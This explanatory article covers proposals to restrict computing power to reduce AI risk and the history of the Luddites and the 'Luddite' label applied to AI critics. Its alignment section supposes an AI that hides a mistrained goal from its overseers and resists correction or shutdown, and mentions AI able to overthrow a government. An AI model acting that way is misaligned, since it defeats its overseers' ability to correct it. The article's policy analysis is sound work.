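# The "Luddite" label and the case for and against restricting computing power to reduce AI risk

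## What is in dispute: faster computers, AI risk and alignment

In artificial intelligence (AI), "compute" means computing power, which chips, data centres and electricity supply. A compute restriction is any rule that limits the making, sale, ownership or use of the chips and data centres on which AI runs. Some people who fear advanced AI want governments to slow, cap or halt the growth of compute. Their opponents often call them Luddites, after the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. The two sides disagree about whether restricting compute would make a disaster less likely or would waste effort that should go into making AI systems safe.

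### Chips, training and inference

A modern AI model is a neural network, a set of billions or trillions of numbers called weights that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition. An ordinary processor works through varied instructions a few at a time, while an AI chip is specialised for this arithmetic and does thousands of multiplications at once. Companies install these chips by the hundred thousand in data centres and connect them so they can work on a single job.

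Training builds a model from data. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, describes a cycle that repeats a huge number of times: the network makes a prediction, a score called the loss measures how wrong it was, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Training a language model has two stages, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant.

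Inference, which means running the finished model for users, takes a large share of the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and the other half for inference, serving around a billion users. Since late 2024, companies have also released models that answer hard questions better by using extra compute during inference to work through many intermediate steps. A limit on training alone would still allow this kind of improvement.

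The unit of account is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication. Total FLOP gives the size of a training run, and FLOP per second the speed of a chip. Sarah Constantin, in *The Transistor Cliff*, gives the formula:

total FLOP = training time × number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of time a chip spends calculating rather than waiting for data from memory or other chips. Sarah Constantin puts it at 30 to 75 per cent at best. Suppose a company runs 100,000 chips for 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation, and each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the rating of Nvidia's H100. A hundred days is 8.6 million seconds, so the run uses about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

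That is a realistic size. Aguirre estimated that training the leading models of early 2025 took 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. If everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds, that much arithmetic would take about a billion years. The largest training run in Epoch AI's list of key findings, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers seldom publish these figures, so larger runs may well have followed.

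### Why compute matters

So far, models trained with more compute have been more capable, and the improvement has been unusually regular. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's loss follows a power law, falling in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is compute. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent, and a thousand times lowers it by about 30 per cent. Small falls in loss have gone with large changes in ability. GPT-2, from 2019, wrote coherent sentences but lapsed into repetition after about a paragraph, while the much larger GPT-3 stayed on topic. Loss is only loosely linked to any particular skill. Aguirre thinks bigger runs will almost certainly bring new abilities, but that it is hard to predict which ones.

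Most of the growth in the computing power (compute) used to train frontier models, the most capable of their day, has come from higher spending. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), this compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these two rates give roughly the fivefold growth in compute. By this rough estimate, which mixes slightly different periods, better chips account for about a quarter of the growth, measured in doublings, and bigger budgets for the rest. A freeze on chip design would not limit spending, the larger factor.

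Better algorithms and data also matter because they reduce the compute needed for a given ability. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculated from this record that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Under the 2020 formula, steady fivefold growth in compute would not produce this acceleration.

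### Alignment and the fear of its failure

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Aguirre divides the task into finding out what people want, building systems that regularly act on it, and building systems that care about it rather than just behave as if they do. Some alignment research consists of experiments on large models, which need a great deal of compute, but alignment theory, the conceptual and mathematical part, needs little.

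The fear comes from how AI models are trained. Developers choose a score, and an algorithm finds weights that earn it. Nobody specifies the goals that result, and nobody can yet identify them from the weights with confidence. A model that scores well may have learned the intended goal or a different one that earned the same score. A wrong goal is a nuisance in a weak model, but a system that could outthink its overseers might hide it and resist correction, since being shut down would interfere with almost any goal. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, said he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. He also gave a one-in-three chance that an AI able to overthrow the government could exist within a year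 if nothing slows development.

Other researchers expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave about a 20 per cent chance that AI's work on its own improvement would, before 2029, produce systems more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance above 50 per cent. Both figures are estimates, but current systems give reason to take the question seriously. According to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

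### Five things a restriction could act on

"Slowing down computers" can mean at least five policies, which act at different points between a chip designer's desk and a finished model.

- Research into faster chips. A limit here would slow the yearly gain in what a dollar of hardware can do. It would take years to show, because today's designs would stay on sale.
- Chip manufacture. A quota on AI chips would limit the world's total stock. Only a handful of companies can make them.
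- Sale and export. Controls on buyers decide who has the chips, and may leave the total as it was. About 72 per cent of global AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues.
- The building of data centres, the subject of the 2026 votes. Refusing a site or a power connection stops one project, though the chips may go elsewhere.
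- The size of training runs. A cap in FLOP on any one model leaves companies free to own as many chips as they like and to use them for other things.

Rules near the top of this list also restrict much work unrelated to dangerous AI, such as weather forecasting and drug research. Those near the bottom are narrower and work faster, but they require someone to monitor what the chips are doing.

A person can want one of these without wanting another. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the same essay, Aguirre proposes a hard limit of 10²⁷ FLOP on the compute that goes into a model, and a second limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on the speed at which it runs. The first limit is about twice the compute used for the Grok 4 run, a gap that training runs would close in about five months at the recent rate of growth. The proposal sets no limit on chip research. It relies on security features inside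 the chips, and a ban on new designs would keep those features from improving, so a supporter of these limits has a reason to oppose such a ban.

A pause is an agreed or imposed halt to the development of more capable AI, whether or not anyone restricts chips. Christiano and Pachocki both propose pauses that would not take away any chips. Christiano wants the leading companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models from theft. Pachocki proposes shared limits, based on loss and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

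### The two camps

One argument for slowing the growth of computing power is that safety research needs time. If each generation of AI arrives before anyone knows how to make it safe, one of them may cause a catastrophe from which humanity cannot recover. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith argues that if surviving such scenarios requires a slowdown, critics who accept that the scenarios are realistic but rule out a slowdown are planning to die in them.

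This camp focuses on compute because it is the most physical of AI's inputs. Anyone can copy software and send it across borders for free, whereas AI chips are scarce, expensive and very hard to make in large numbers. The camp's demands range from Aguirre's caps to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call to shut down all large computing clusters. At a panel in November 2026, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause on frontier training (Ana Maria Constantin, *DealBook AGI panel*, 2026).

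The other camp holds that effort belongs in alignment itself, and that limits on computers are futile or harmful. Several of its arguments appear among the objections collected in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*: a slowdown buys a few years at most before the same disaster, it requires convincing an impossible number of people, and fast progress now may be safer because it makes later progress smoother. There is a positive argument as well. A forum comment, *Here's why I personally think solving AI alignment is more effective*, holds that aligned AI could protect the world from other dangerous technologies, and that steering one technology is easier than slowing technology in general. The last part has less force against a rule on AI chips, which is also an attempt to steer one technology. Barnett, in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, makes a more limited plea,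 asking people worried about AI not to rush into hasty measures because they seem better than nothing. (A neo-Luddite is a modern critic of technology who accepts the old name, or to whom opponents apply it.)

Many people support both restraint and technical work on alignment. Carlsmith supports restraint and rejects the idea of giving up on technical safety work. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, wants a leading company to stop its research into more capable models and move the staff to alignment and products, resuming if nobody follows. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, recalls that until about 2023 the AI safety community thought a global pause unlikely and prepared to use any lead over rivals for alignment research. Opinion then swung towards a pause. Alexander thinks it swung too far and wants the older plan kept ready as a backup. Herd and cousin_it (2026)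 debated how to divide money and effort in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* and persuaded each other on many points.

Much of the remaining disagreement between the camps is about how hard alignment is. Herd wrote in *Seth Herd's Shortform* that if alignment is very hard, people must shut development down or probably die, and that if it is less hard, they should mostly work on alignment.

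### Four questions about any restriction

Whether a restriction is constructive depends on whether it slows the danger more than it slows protection against it, whether its effect lasts, whether anyone can enforce it, and whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

Differential technological development is the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that protection arrives first. Slowing everything equally gains little. Restricting compute is an awkward way to carry out this policy because alignment experiments run on the same chips as the models that people fear, although alignment theory needs hardly any chips and would continue. Carlsmith expects AI systems to do much of the alignment research in future, and a halt that also stopped those systems would waste the extra time it was meant to provide.

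The effect of a restriction on computing power can fade in two ways. Better algorithms raise effective compute (physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it), so the same number of chips can do more each year. A restriction can also leave a compute overhang, a stock of chips beyond what current AI uses, that developers could start using at once when new software arrives or a pause ends. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) sensibly argue in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that an overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained before it. Caps set in FLOP also weaken as hardware gets cheaper, Aguirre concedes, because more people can afford a run above the limit. At the recent rate of improvement, the same money would buy about seven times as much computing after five years.

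People disagree about how hard a limit would be to enforce. Aguirre thinks it would need the cooperation of only a handful of large companies, because so few make the chips. The entrepreneur Max Hodak, on the same panel as Hendrycks, said that a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". Enforcement depends heavily on whether the parties want to keep the agreement, and Carlsmith gives a toy model of two rival countries. In it, the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if the rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If the rival rushes, you do better to rush. If the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10 to 50 per cent, so you may well prefer to wait. Both countries rushing and both waiting are therefore stable outcomes. An agreement to wait could partly enforce itself, provided that both governments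 believe numbers like these, but a government that thinks the danger is imaginary will rush whatever its rival does.

Whether the downsides of restricting computing power are acceptable is the hardest of the four questions to settle, because the answer depends on how much risk a person thinks AI poses. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, calls the stakes of over-regulation minuscule compared with those of doing too little. That follows if catastrophe is likely and a restriction would prevent it, but much less clearly if either is doubtful. Carlsmith, who also takes the danger seriously, lists substantial downsides: later benefits from safe AI, power concentrated in whoever runs the controls, and ground lost to authoritarian governments that do not hold back.

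## Who the Luddites were and how their name became a reproach

People who call a limit on computing power "Luddite" usually mean that its supporters misunderstand what machines do for the world and will lose in any case. Both charges rest on a partly wrong picture of the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and about 1817. These workers did lose, but they knew their machines well, chose their targets with some care and had specific demands about pay and quality.

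### The machines they broke

The trouble began in March 1811 in the villages around Nottingham, among framework knitters, who made stockings and lace on a hand-worked machine called a stocking frame. The novelist Pynchon (1984) pointed out in *Is It O.K. to Be a Luddite?* that, by tradition, a clergyman had invented the frame in 1589, more than two centuries earlier. Most knitters worked at home or in small workshops, on frames they rented from hosiers, the merchants who sold the stockings.

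They objected to what some hosiers did with the frames. These hosiers cut pay, hired people who had never served an apprenticeship, and used wide frames to knit broad sheets of fabric, which workers cut up and sewed into cheap stockings that soon came apart. In a Luddite song quoted in Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*, the singers ask for "full fashioned work at the old fashioned price". The bands broke these hosiers' frames and tended to leave others alone. In December 1811 the *Leeds Mercury* reported that they had smashed four of the six frames in one house and spared the other two because the owners of those two had not lowered wages.

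Threatening letters to employers carried the signature of Ned Ludd, sometimes with the title General or King. According to the story, Ludd was a Leicestershire youth who smashed two knitting frames in a rage in 1779. The Nottingham press printed the story in December 1811, but nobody has found independent evidence for it.

In the West Riding of Yorkshire, the most active Luddites were the croppers, according to Murray State University's regional history of the movement. Croppers finished woollen cloth by raising the loose fibres and trimming them level with enormous hand shears. The gig mill mechanised the raising and the shearing frame mechanised the trimming, so the croppers really were opposing labour-saving machinery. In April 1812 more than a hundred men attacked Rawfolds Mill, where William Cartwright had installed shearing frames. Cartwright and a few guards drove them off, and two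 of the attackers died of their wounds. Later that month croppers shot dead another manufacturer, William Horsfall.

In Lancashire and neighbouring Cheshire, the Luddites targeted power looms, which wove cotton by steam. In April 1812, crowds attacked a mill at Middleton and burned down another at Westhoughton. Food was expensive that spring, and the attacks overlapped with food riots, trade-union organising and the campaign for political reform, so it is hard to say how much of the violence was about looms. Smaller outbreaks followed in the Midlands in 1814 and 1816. In the last big raid, in June 1816, a band wrecked more than 50 lace machines at a factory in Loughborough, and the hangings that followed ended the movement.

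### Soldiers, the death penalty and Byron

The government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, far more than Wellington took to fight Napoleon's forces in the Iberian peninsula in 1808, as the historian Hobsbawm (1952) noted in *The machine breakers*. The soldiers caught hardly anyone, so in February 1812 ministers proposed making frame-breaking punishable by death and requiring people to tell the magistrates if a frame was broken in their house.

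According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Lord Liverpool, speaking for the government, admitted in the House of Lords on 27 February that the main difficulty was catching people. He thought the fear of hanging would work where lesser punishments had failed, and added that the law would be temporary so that Parliament could see how well it worked.

Lord Byron, aged 24 and not yet famous as a poet, gave his first speech in reply. He had just come from Nottinghamshire, where bands had broken 40 frames the evening before he left. He said the army marched from village to village and arrived after the damage was done. He did not defend the violence, but he thought only absolute want could have driven once industrious people to it. One type of frame let one man do the work of many but produced poor cloth, which the trade called "Spider work". The underlying cause of the distress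 was 18 years of war policy, which had ruined the export trade. Byron asked for an inquiry and some conciliation before any hanging. He told the Lords that convicting a starving knitter under the new law would require "Twelve Butchers for a Jury" and a judge like Jeffreys, who was notorious for the mass executions of 1685.

Lord Holland made the better practical argument, that more severe punishments make offenders harder to detect and convict. He said he had it on good authority that the prospect of this law was already making detection less likely. Byron had made a similar point about accomplices: men who refused to testify against one another when the penalty was transportation to a penal colony would hardly do so when it was death. Holland added that stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a canal was also a capital crime, so one more death penalty would hardly impress anybody. The Frame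 Breaking Act still became law on 20 March 1812. By then the *Morning Chronicle* had anonymously printed Byron's poem *Ode to the Framers of the Frame Bill*, which sarcastically advised hanging weavers in clusters round each factory.

Parliament repealed the act in December 1813. The heaviest punishments were in Yorkshire, under other laws. In January 1813, 17 men convicted by a special court at York were hanged, three for Horsfall's murder and the rest for the attack on Rawfolds and for robberies. Yorkshire Luddism did not recover. In Lancashire, leniency seems to have done more than punishment to weaken the movement. Murray State University's history attributes its decline there to the acquittal of dozens of accused men at Lancaster, followed by royal pardons for those who took an oath of loyalty.

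### Rage, bargaining or the defence of old laws

For more than a century, most writers treated Luddism as a blind reaction to progress. As late as 1950, a respected book called it a "pointless, frenzied, industrial Jacquerie", a reference to the French peasant revolt of 1358. Two years later, Hobsbawm quoted the phrase to attack it.

Hobsbawm showed that English workers had been destroying property to win disputes for at least a century before the Luddites. He called this "collective bargaining by riot". West Country weavers wrecked looms and spoiled wool in 1726 and 1727, and won something close to a collective contract. Miners in Northumberland burned pit-head machinery in the 1740s and won a sizeable rise. In 1802 the shearmen of Wiltshire, who did the same work as Yorkshire's croppers, put pressure on unpopular employers by burning hayricks and cutting down their trees as well as attacking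 their mills.

Frame-breaking suited the knitting trade. Knitters lived scattered over many villages, had no strike fund and could not legally form a union. An ordinary strike would fail as soon as a few hungry families went back to work, but nobody could work a broken frame. In 1814 the town clerk of Nottingham explained that knitters could strike against one particular firm because most of its workers owned their own frames. He thought destroying frames was perhaps the most effective tactic against firms that rented them out.

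Hobsbawm accepted that workers also opposed some new machines themselves, but found that they were selective. Between 1778 and 1780, Lancashire crowds spared spinning jennies (machines that spin many threads at once) with 24 spindles or fewer, which a family could use at home, and smashed larger ones, which suited only factories. Printers hardly objected to power presses after 1815. Coal miners rioted as much as other workers, but they did not resist new techniques because these did not affect the position of skilled men.

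E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class*, published in 1963, added the legal background to this account. Old statutes had restricted gig mills and required apprenticeships in many trades, and workers spent years and much money petitioning Parliament to enforce them. Parliament had forbidden trade unions in 1799 and 1800, and in 1809 it repealed the rules for the woollen industry instead of enforcing them. In Thompson's reading, the Luddites were defending customs and laws that had protected their trades, and opposing a new doctrine that left wages and quality to the market. He titled his chapter on them "An Army of Redressers", meaning people who put right a wrong.

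Thompson also believed that some Luddites were preparing a political uprising. Other historians, among them Malcolm Thomis in 1970, thought this claim relied too heavily on the reports of government spies, and it remains the weakest part of the account. The explanations based on bargaining and on law are reasonably compatible. Bargaining by riot describes Nottingham best. It is harder to argue that the Yorkshire Luddites were not hostile to machines, because the croppers there wanted the shearing frame gone whatever wage came with it. But Jones (2006), in *Against Technology*, a history of how later generations used the Luddites, observes that they were technologists themselves, skilled operators of heavy and complicated equipment who were fighting to keep control of it.

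### Whether it ever worked

Machine breaking did not stop industrialisation, and its record in delaying particular machines is uneven. The Wiltshire shearmen seem to have succeeded for a time. Petitioners in 1816 recalled that the town of Trowbridge had no gig mills or shearing frames in wartime, and complained that they were now increasing every day. In Yorkshire, however, the number of mechanical shears rose from about 100 in 1806 to more than 1,400 in 1817, by the croppers' own count, and most of the county's croppers were out of work or short of it.

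The best evidence comes from a later and larger revolt. In 1830 farm labourers across southern and eastern England rose against threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. They signed their threats "Captain Swing". Hand threshing had supplied up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-powered machine increased output per worker fivefold. There were more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties, and rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. The courts passed 252 death sentences, but only a small fraction were carried out.

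Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested how far threshing machines caused the riots. They searched regional newspapers for farm sales and advertisements that mentioned the machines, added locations from agricultural surveys, and compared 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 26.1 per cent in parishes where they found a machine and 13.6 per cent elsewhere.

That comparison alone cannot establish the cause. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the effect. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which grew poorly on heavy English clay, so farmers in parishes with lighter soil bought more machines for a reason unrelated to their labourers' temper. Those parishes also had more riots in 1830, but not before. By this method, each extra machine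 led to about 6.5 more riots, compared with about 0.4 in the plain comparison. Part of this wide gap arises because the newspapers missed most machines. Of 320 parishes where rioters attacked a thresher, only 36 had advertised one. The study gives good reason to believe that machines caused riots, but its estimates of how many are much less reliable.

The riots probably slowed the adoption of machines, but by how much is uncertain. Hobsbawm thought the labourers of 1830 were the most effective machine breakers of all, because threshing machines did not return on anything like the old scale. A longer draft of the same study, Voth and Caprettini (2017, revised 2019), supports this. Over the next two decades, parishes at an average distance from the riots took up 42 per cent more labour-saving machinery than parishes where riots had occurred. They also had a third more inventors with patents.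 The published version omits these results. The count of machines again comes from advertisements, and a farmer who had seen his neighbour's barn burn might well have kept his thresher but stopped advertising it.

It helped the machine-breakers that many owners were half-hearted about their machines. Early machines were expensive and unreliable, and few paid for themselves quickly. In 1830 some Wiltshire farmers left their threshers in the open for the crowd to find, and the home secretary had to rebuke magistrates who were recommending that farmers give them up. The companies that own AI data centres show no such reluctance about keeping their machines.

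In a post for LSE, Caprettini and Voth suggest better welfare and more alternative employment rather than slowing the spread of technology. Their results give this some support, because the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where a labourer could look for other work.

### The "Luddite fallacy" and the lost decades

Economists named a mistake in reasoning after the Luddites. The "Luddite fallacy" is the belief that labour-saving machines reduce the total amount of work, so that each new machine leaves more people permanently unemployed.

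1. A hundred knitters make 10 pairs of stockings a week each, or 1,000 pairs in all. A better frame lets each of them make 20, so 50 knitters could now do the same work.
2. Each pair costs less to make, and competition between hosiers brings down the price.
3. Cheaper stockings sell in larger numbers. If sales double to 2,000 pairs, all 100 knitters keep their jobs. If sales reach only 1,200, the trade needs 60 of them.
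4. Customers who spend less on stockings have money left for other things, and the hosiers spend or invest their extra profit. Somebody has to make what they buy, so in time there is work for the other 40.

The fallacy is to stop after the first step. Members of the House of Lords were already making this argument in 1812. The Lord Chancellor said the knitters were damaging their own interests, since every improvement in machinery worked to their advantage. Lord Lauderdale blamed government policy for much of the distress but agreed about the machines. He said demand for labour was always higher "in a very short time" after an improvement than before it. The argument has held up very well as an account of total employment over the long run, since two centuries of machinery did not produce mass permanent unemployment.

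It offers much less to the 40 knitters. They may have to move, learn another trade and accept lower pay, and the four steps don't specify how long this takes. Byron had seen a further difficulty in 1812. The war had closed export markets and finished goods were rotting in warehouses, so cheaper stockings could not find new buyers and the third step failed. He granted that in good times the larger frames might have enriched the masters without hurting the workers. David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, at first believed that machinery benefited every class, but in 1821 he wrote that it could injure workers.

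Wage data largely support Ricardo. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12 per cent. Most of the gain went to profits. Allen called the period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory towns in the 1840s. Other historians, notably Gregory Clark, find that wages rose earlier, and the estimates depend heavily on how prices are measured. Still, on Allen's figures, a knitter who was 25 in 1811 would have been past 50 before the general improvement became clear, and by then his trade was in a wretched state.

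Economists disagree about why wages eventually caught up. In *The Technology Trap* (2019), Carl Benedikt Frey attributes much of the rise to a change in technology. Early textile machinery replaced skilled adults, often with children, whereas later machines made workers more productive and raised demand for their skills. On this view, the Luddites were right about their own prospects, but their grandchildren benefited from their defeat. In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson give more weight to politics. They argue that wages rose once industries such as the railways created new kinds of work and workers had gained unions and the vote. Neither development followed automatically from the machines. If they are right, the optimistic argument holds only under conditions that people had to fight for.

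The Luddite fallacy and the reply to it are both about jobs and wages, so someone who fears that a machine might kill people has not committed the fallacy, even if the fear is mistaken for other reasons.

### From a movement to an insult

According to a 1998 article in Books & Culture, the word Luddite stayed on the fringes of ordinary English for some 180 years, as a term for an irrational and violent fear of machines. The physicist and novelist C. P. Snow applied it to intellectuals in a celebrated 1959 Cambridge lecture on the gulf between scientists and literary people. In a part that Cambridge University Press lists as *Intellectuals as natural Luddites* (2014), Snow said that western intellectuals outside the sciences had never tried, wanted or been able to understand the industrial revolution.

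Snow's complaint was moral. He said industrialisation was "the only hope of the poor", who had left the land for the factories wherever they had the chance. He respected anyone who chose to live without modern comforts, but not those who would impose that choice on people with no say in it. This is a more serious charge than ignorance, and people who want to slow a useful technology have to answer it. Snow made the Luddites' name a reproach against comfortable professors, but the charge has very little to do with the Luddites of 1812, who were poor artisans trying to stay in their trades.

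Pynchon objected to this 25 years later. In his view, "Luddite" let Snow and others call their opponents reactionary and anti-capitalist at the same time. He cited the age of the stocking frame as evidence against a mindless fear of novelty. People had lived with the machine for two centuries and had watched it put others out of work and become the property of men who hired workers but did no knitting themselves. He called what followed "open-eyed class war". Pynchon doubted that computers would provoke anything similar, since writers were rushing to buy word processors. But he expected a great challenge when research in artificial intelligence, molecular biology and robotics converged, and hoped that it would catch even the generals unprepared.

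Some critics of technology had by then begun to call themselves Luddites. Jones traces this to the counterculture of the 1960s and to a change in what people meant by technology. The Luddites and their contemporaries spoke of "machinery", meaning particular devices in particular workshops. By the middle of the twentieth century, many writers described technology as a single autonomous force, which made it possible to oppose technology as a whole.

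The psychologist Chellis Glendinning set out a programme for the new outlook in *Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto* (1990), written for the magazine *Utne Reader*. Its first principle is that neo-Luddites "are not anti-technology", but it also demands the dismantling of nuclear, chemical, genetic, electromagnetic and computer technologies, and of television. Glendinning argued that making and using computers causes disease, and that computers concentrate political power and cut people off from direct experience. She did not raise the concern AI researchers now have that machines might escape human control.

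In January 1995, the writer Kirkpatrick Sale took a sledgehammer to a computer on stage at a forum organised by the magazine Utne Reader. His book on the Luddites, *Rebels Against the Future*, came out the same year. The magazine's article *The Luddites are Back* notes that, unlike in 1812, no police came. The manifesto of Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", also appeared in 1995. He had killed three people and injured many more with homemade bombs in a campaign against industrial society. Newspapers linked him with neo-Luddism, and people began to associate the name with terrorism. Jones later met activists who treated Kaczynski as a dark joke or even a hero. Jones also had a neighbour, a retired teacher and organic gardener, who proudly called herself a Luddite and drove a computerised hybrid car.

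By then the word covered almost any unease about modern life. When Jones asked people what a Luddite was, several guessed a member of an obscure religious sect, and many said someone who hated computers or refused to carry a mobile phone. He would describe Yorkshiremen smashing cloth-finishing machines, careful not to attribute any philosophy to them, and his listeners would immediately say they shared the Luddites' philosophy. The name of an organised fight over wages had come to mean a personal attitude, which both admirers and critics attributed to the Luddites of 1811.

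Some more recent writers want to restore the older meaning. In *Blood in the Machine* (2023), the journalist Brian Merchant retells the rising as a revolt against the owners of machines and compares those owners with today's technology companies. Jathan Sadowski, a social scientist who has publicly called himself a Luddite, argues in *The Mechanic and the Luddite* (2025) that people should ask whose interests a machine serves before they accept it. Both writers are closer to Hobsbawm and Thompson than to Glendinning, because they object to who controls a technology and on what terms. Snow's sense of the word is still the common one, however, and a Washington think tank used it when it gave its mock Luddite Award for 2015 to people who had warned that AI could be catastrophic.

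## How the label came to be used against people who fear AI

Fifteen years before that award, people were already arguing about whether it is Luddite to fear intelligent machines. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, set off the argument with an essay in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) proposed that humanity give up some kinds of research altogether.

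### Joy's essay and the replies to it

Joy worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, which means building machines out of individual molecules. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, an engineered germ or an intelligent robot could make copies of itself. Nuclear weapons also need rare materials, but Joy feared that knowledge alone would soon let a small group cause destruction on a similar scale. He rejected the idea of building defences because he thought a shield able to stop self-copying machines would be about as dangerous as the machines. The only option he saw left was what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

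Faster chips were a large part of his worry. Joy had expected them to stop improving around 2010, until new work on molecular electronics convinced him that progress could last another 30 years. By 2030, he wrote, people would probably be able to build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. That was a good forecast, although silicon chips reached that power without molecular electronics. A home computer in 2000 did roughly a billion operations a second, and a single H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, does about a million times as many, though with less precise numbers. Joy wanted to limit knowledge rather than chips, a much broader aim and harder to enforce. He admitted that ideas, unlike uranium, don't have to be mined and that anyone can copy them.

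Joy expected people to call him a Luddite. He had first come across one of his worries in a book by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, in a passage headed "The New Luddite Challenge". It describes people drifting into depending on machines so much that turning them off would amount to suicide. The reader learns only on the next page that Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wrote it. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski criminally insane and "clearly a Luddite", but added that "simply saying this does not dismiss his argument". Joy said he was not a Luddite. He had spent 25 years writing software and helping to design processors, and he thought the Industrial Revolution had improved everyone's life immeasurably.

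This did not protect Joy from the label. In *Re: Luddites are everywhere!* (More, 2000), a message of 14 March to a mailing list for technology enthusiasts, the philosopher Max More answered a member who had called Joy's essay "pretty standard Luddite stuff". The only thing the member found bizarre was that a founder of Sun had written it. Danaylov (2010), in *Bill Joy At TED*, recalled a "huge outcry" from people who alleged that Joy was a Luddite with ideological links to Kaczynski.

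The published replies were much better than that. In *Promise + Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) accepted most of the danger and said he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought the machines Joy feared were impossible. But he thought Joy's remedy was too broad. He argued that nobody can halt nanotechnology as a field, because countless separate projects are making things smaller, and that a ban would push the work underground to less responsible people. He did accept what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. For example, engineers could agree never to build a machine able to copy itself in the natural environment, or could make self-copying machines fetch their copying instructions from a secure central server.

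More replied at length in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), calling relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling". He argued that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with so much medical and military value, and that if only the responsible ones did, they would be left defenseless against the rest. Meanwhile, people would go on dying of diseases that the same technologies might cure. More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is a good bet because it requires little sacrifice and may bring an infinite reward. He thought Joy had made caution look like a similarly good bet by overrating its chance of success and ignoring most of its drawbacks. More also disagreed with Joy about values, writing that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, it might not be the right choice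 for people who prize the free search for knowledge, a position few opponents of AI limits would take today.

Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, wrote that Joy was "No luddite" but had left society out of his forecast. Enthusiasts in the 1950s had expected a small nuclear plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, treaties and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had greatly slowed nuclear power. Brown and Duguid expected similar forces to act on robots. They also thought the danger was remote, because robots could not learn in any significant way and computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the common sense of a five-year-old. Their confidence about learning now seems mistaken. Their point about nuclear power holds up better, but it supports Joy's argument at least as much as it weakens it, since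 it means that people can slow a technology they distrust.

### The Luddite Award

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, used to give a mock prize, the Luddite Award, for the year's worst obstruction of new technology. On 21 December 2015 it announced ten nominees and opened an online poll (ITIF 2015). The list began with "alarmists", including Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, "touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse". The other nominees included campaigners against autonomous weapons, states that had banned red-light cameras, and the American paper industry, which opposed electronic labels.

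ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, said the award showed how "misunderstood self-interest or misbegotten ideology can stifle progress". He compared the nominees with Ned Ludd, who he said wanted to smash mechanised looms, though the machines in the legend were knitting frames. A VentureBeat writer thought Musk was the last person who should be called an enemy of the future, because he made electric cars and rockets and had helped found OpenAI that same month.

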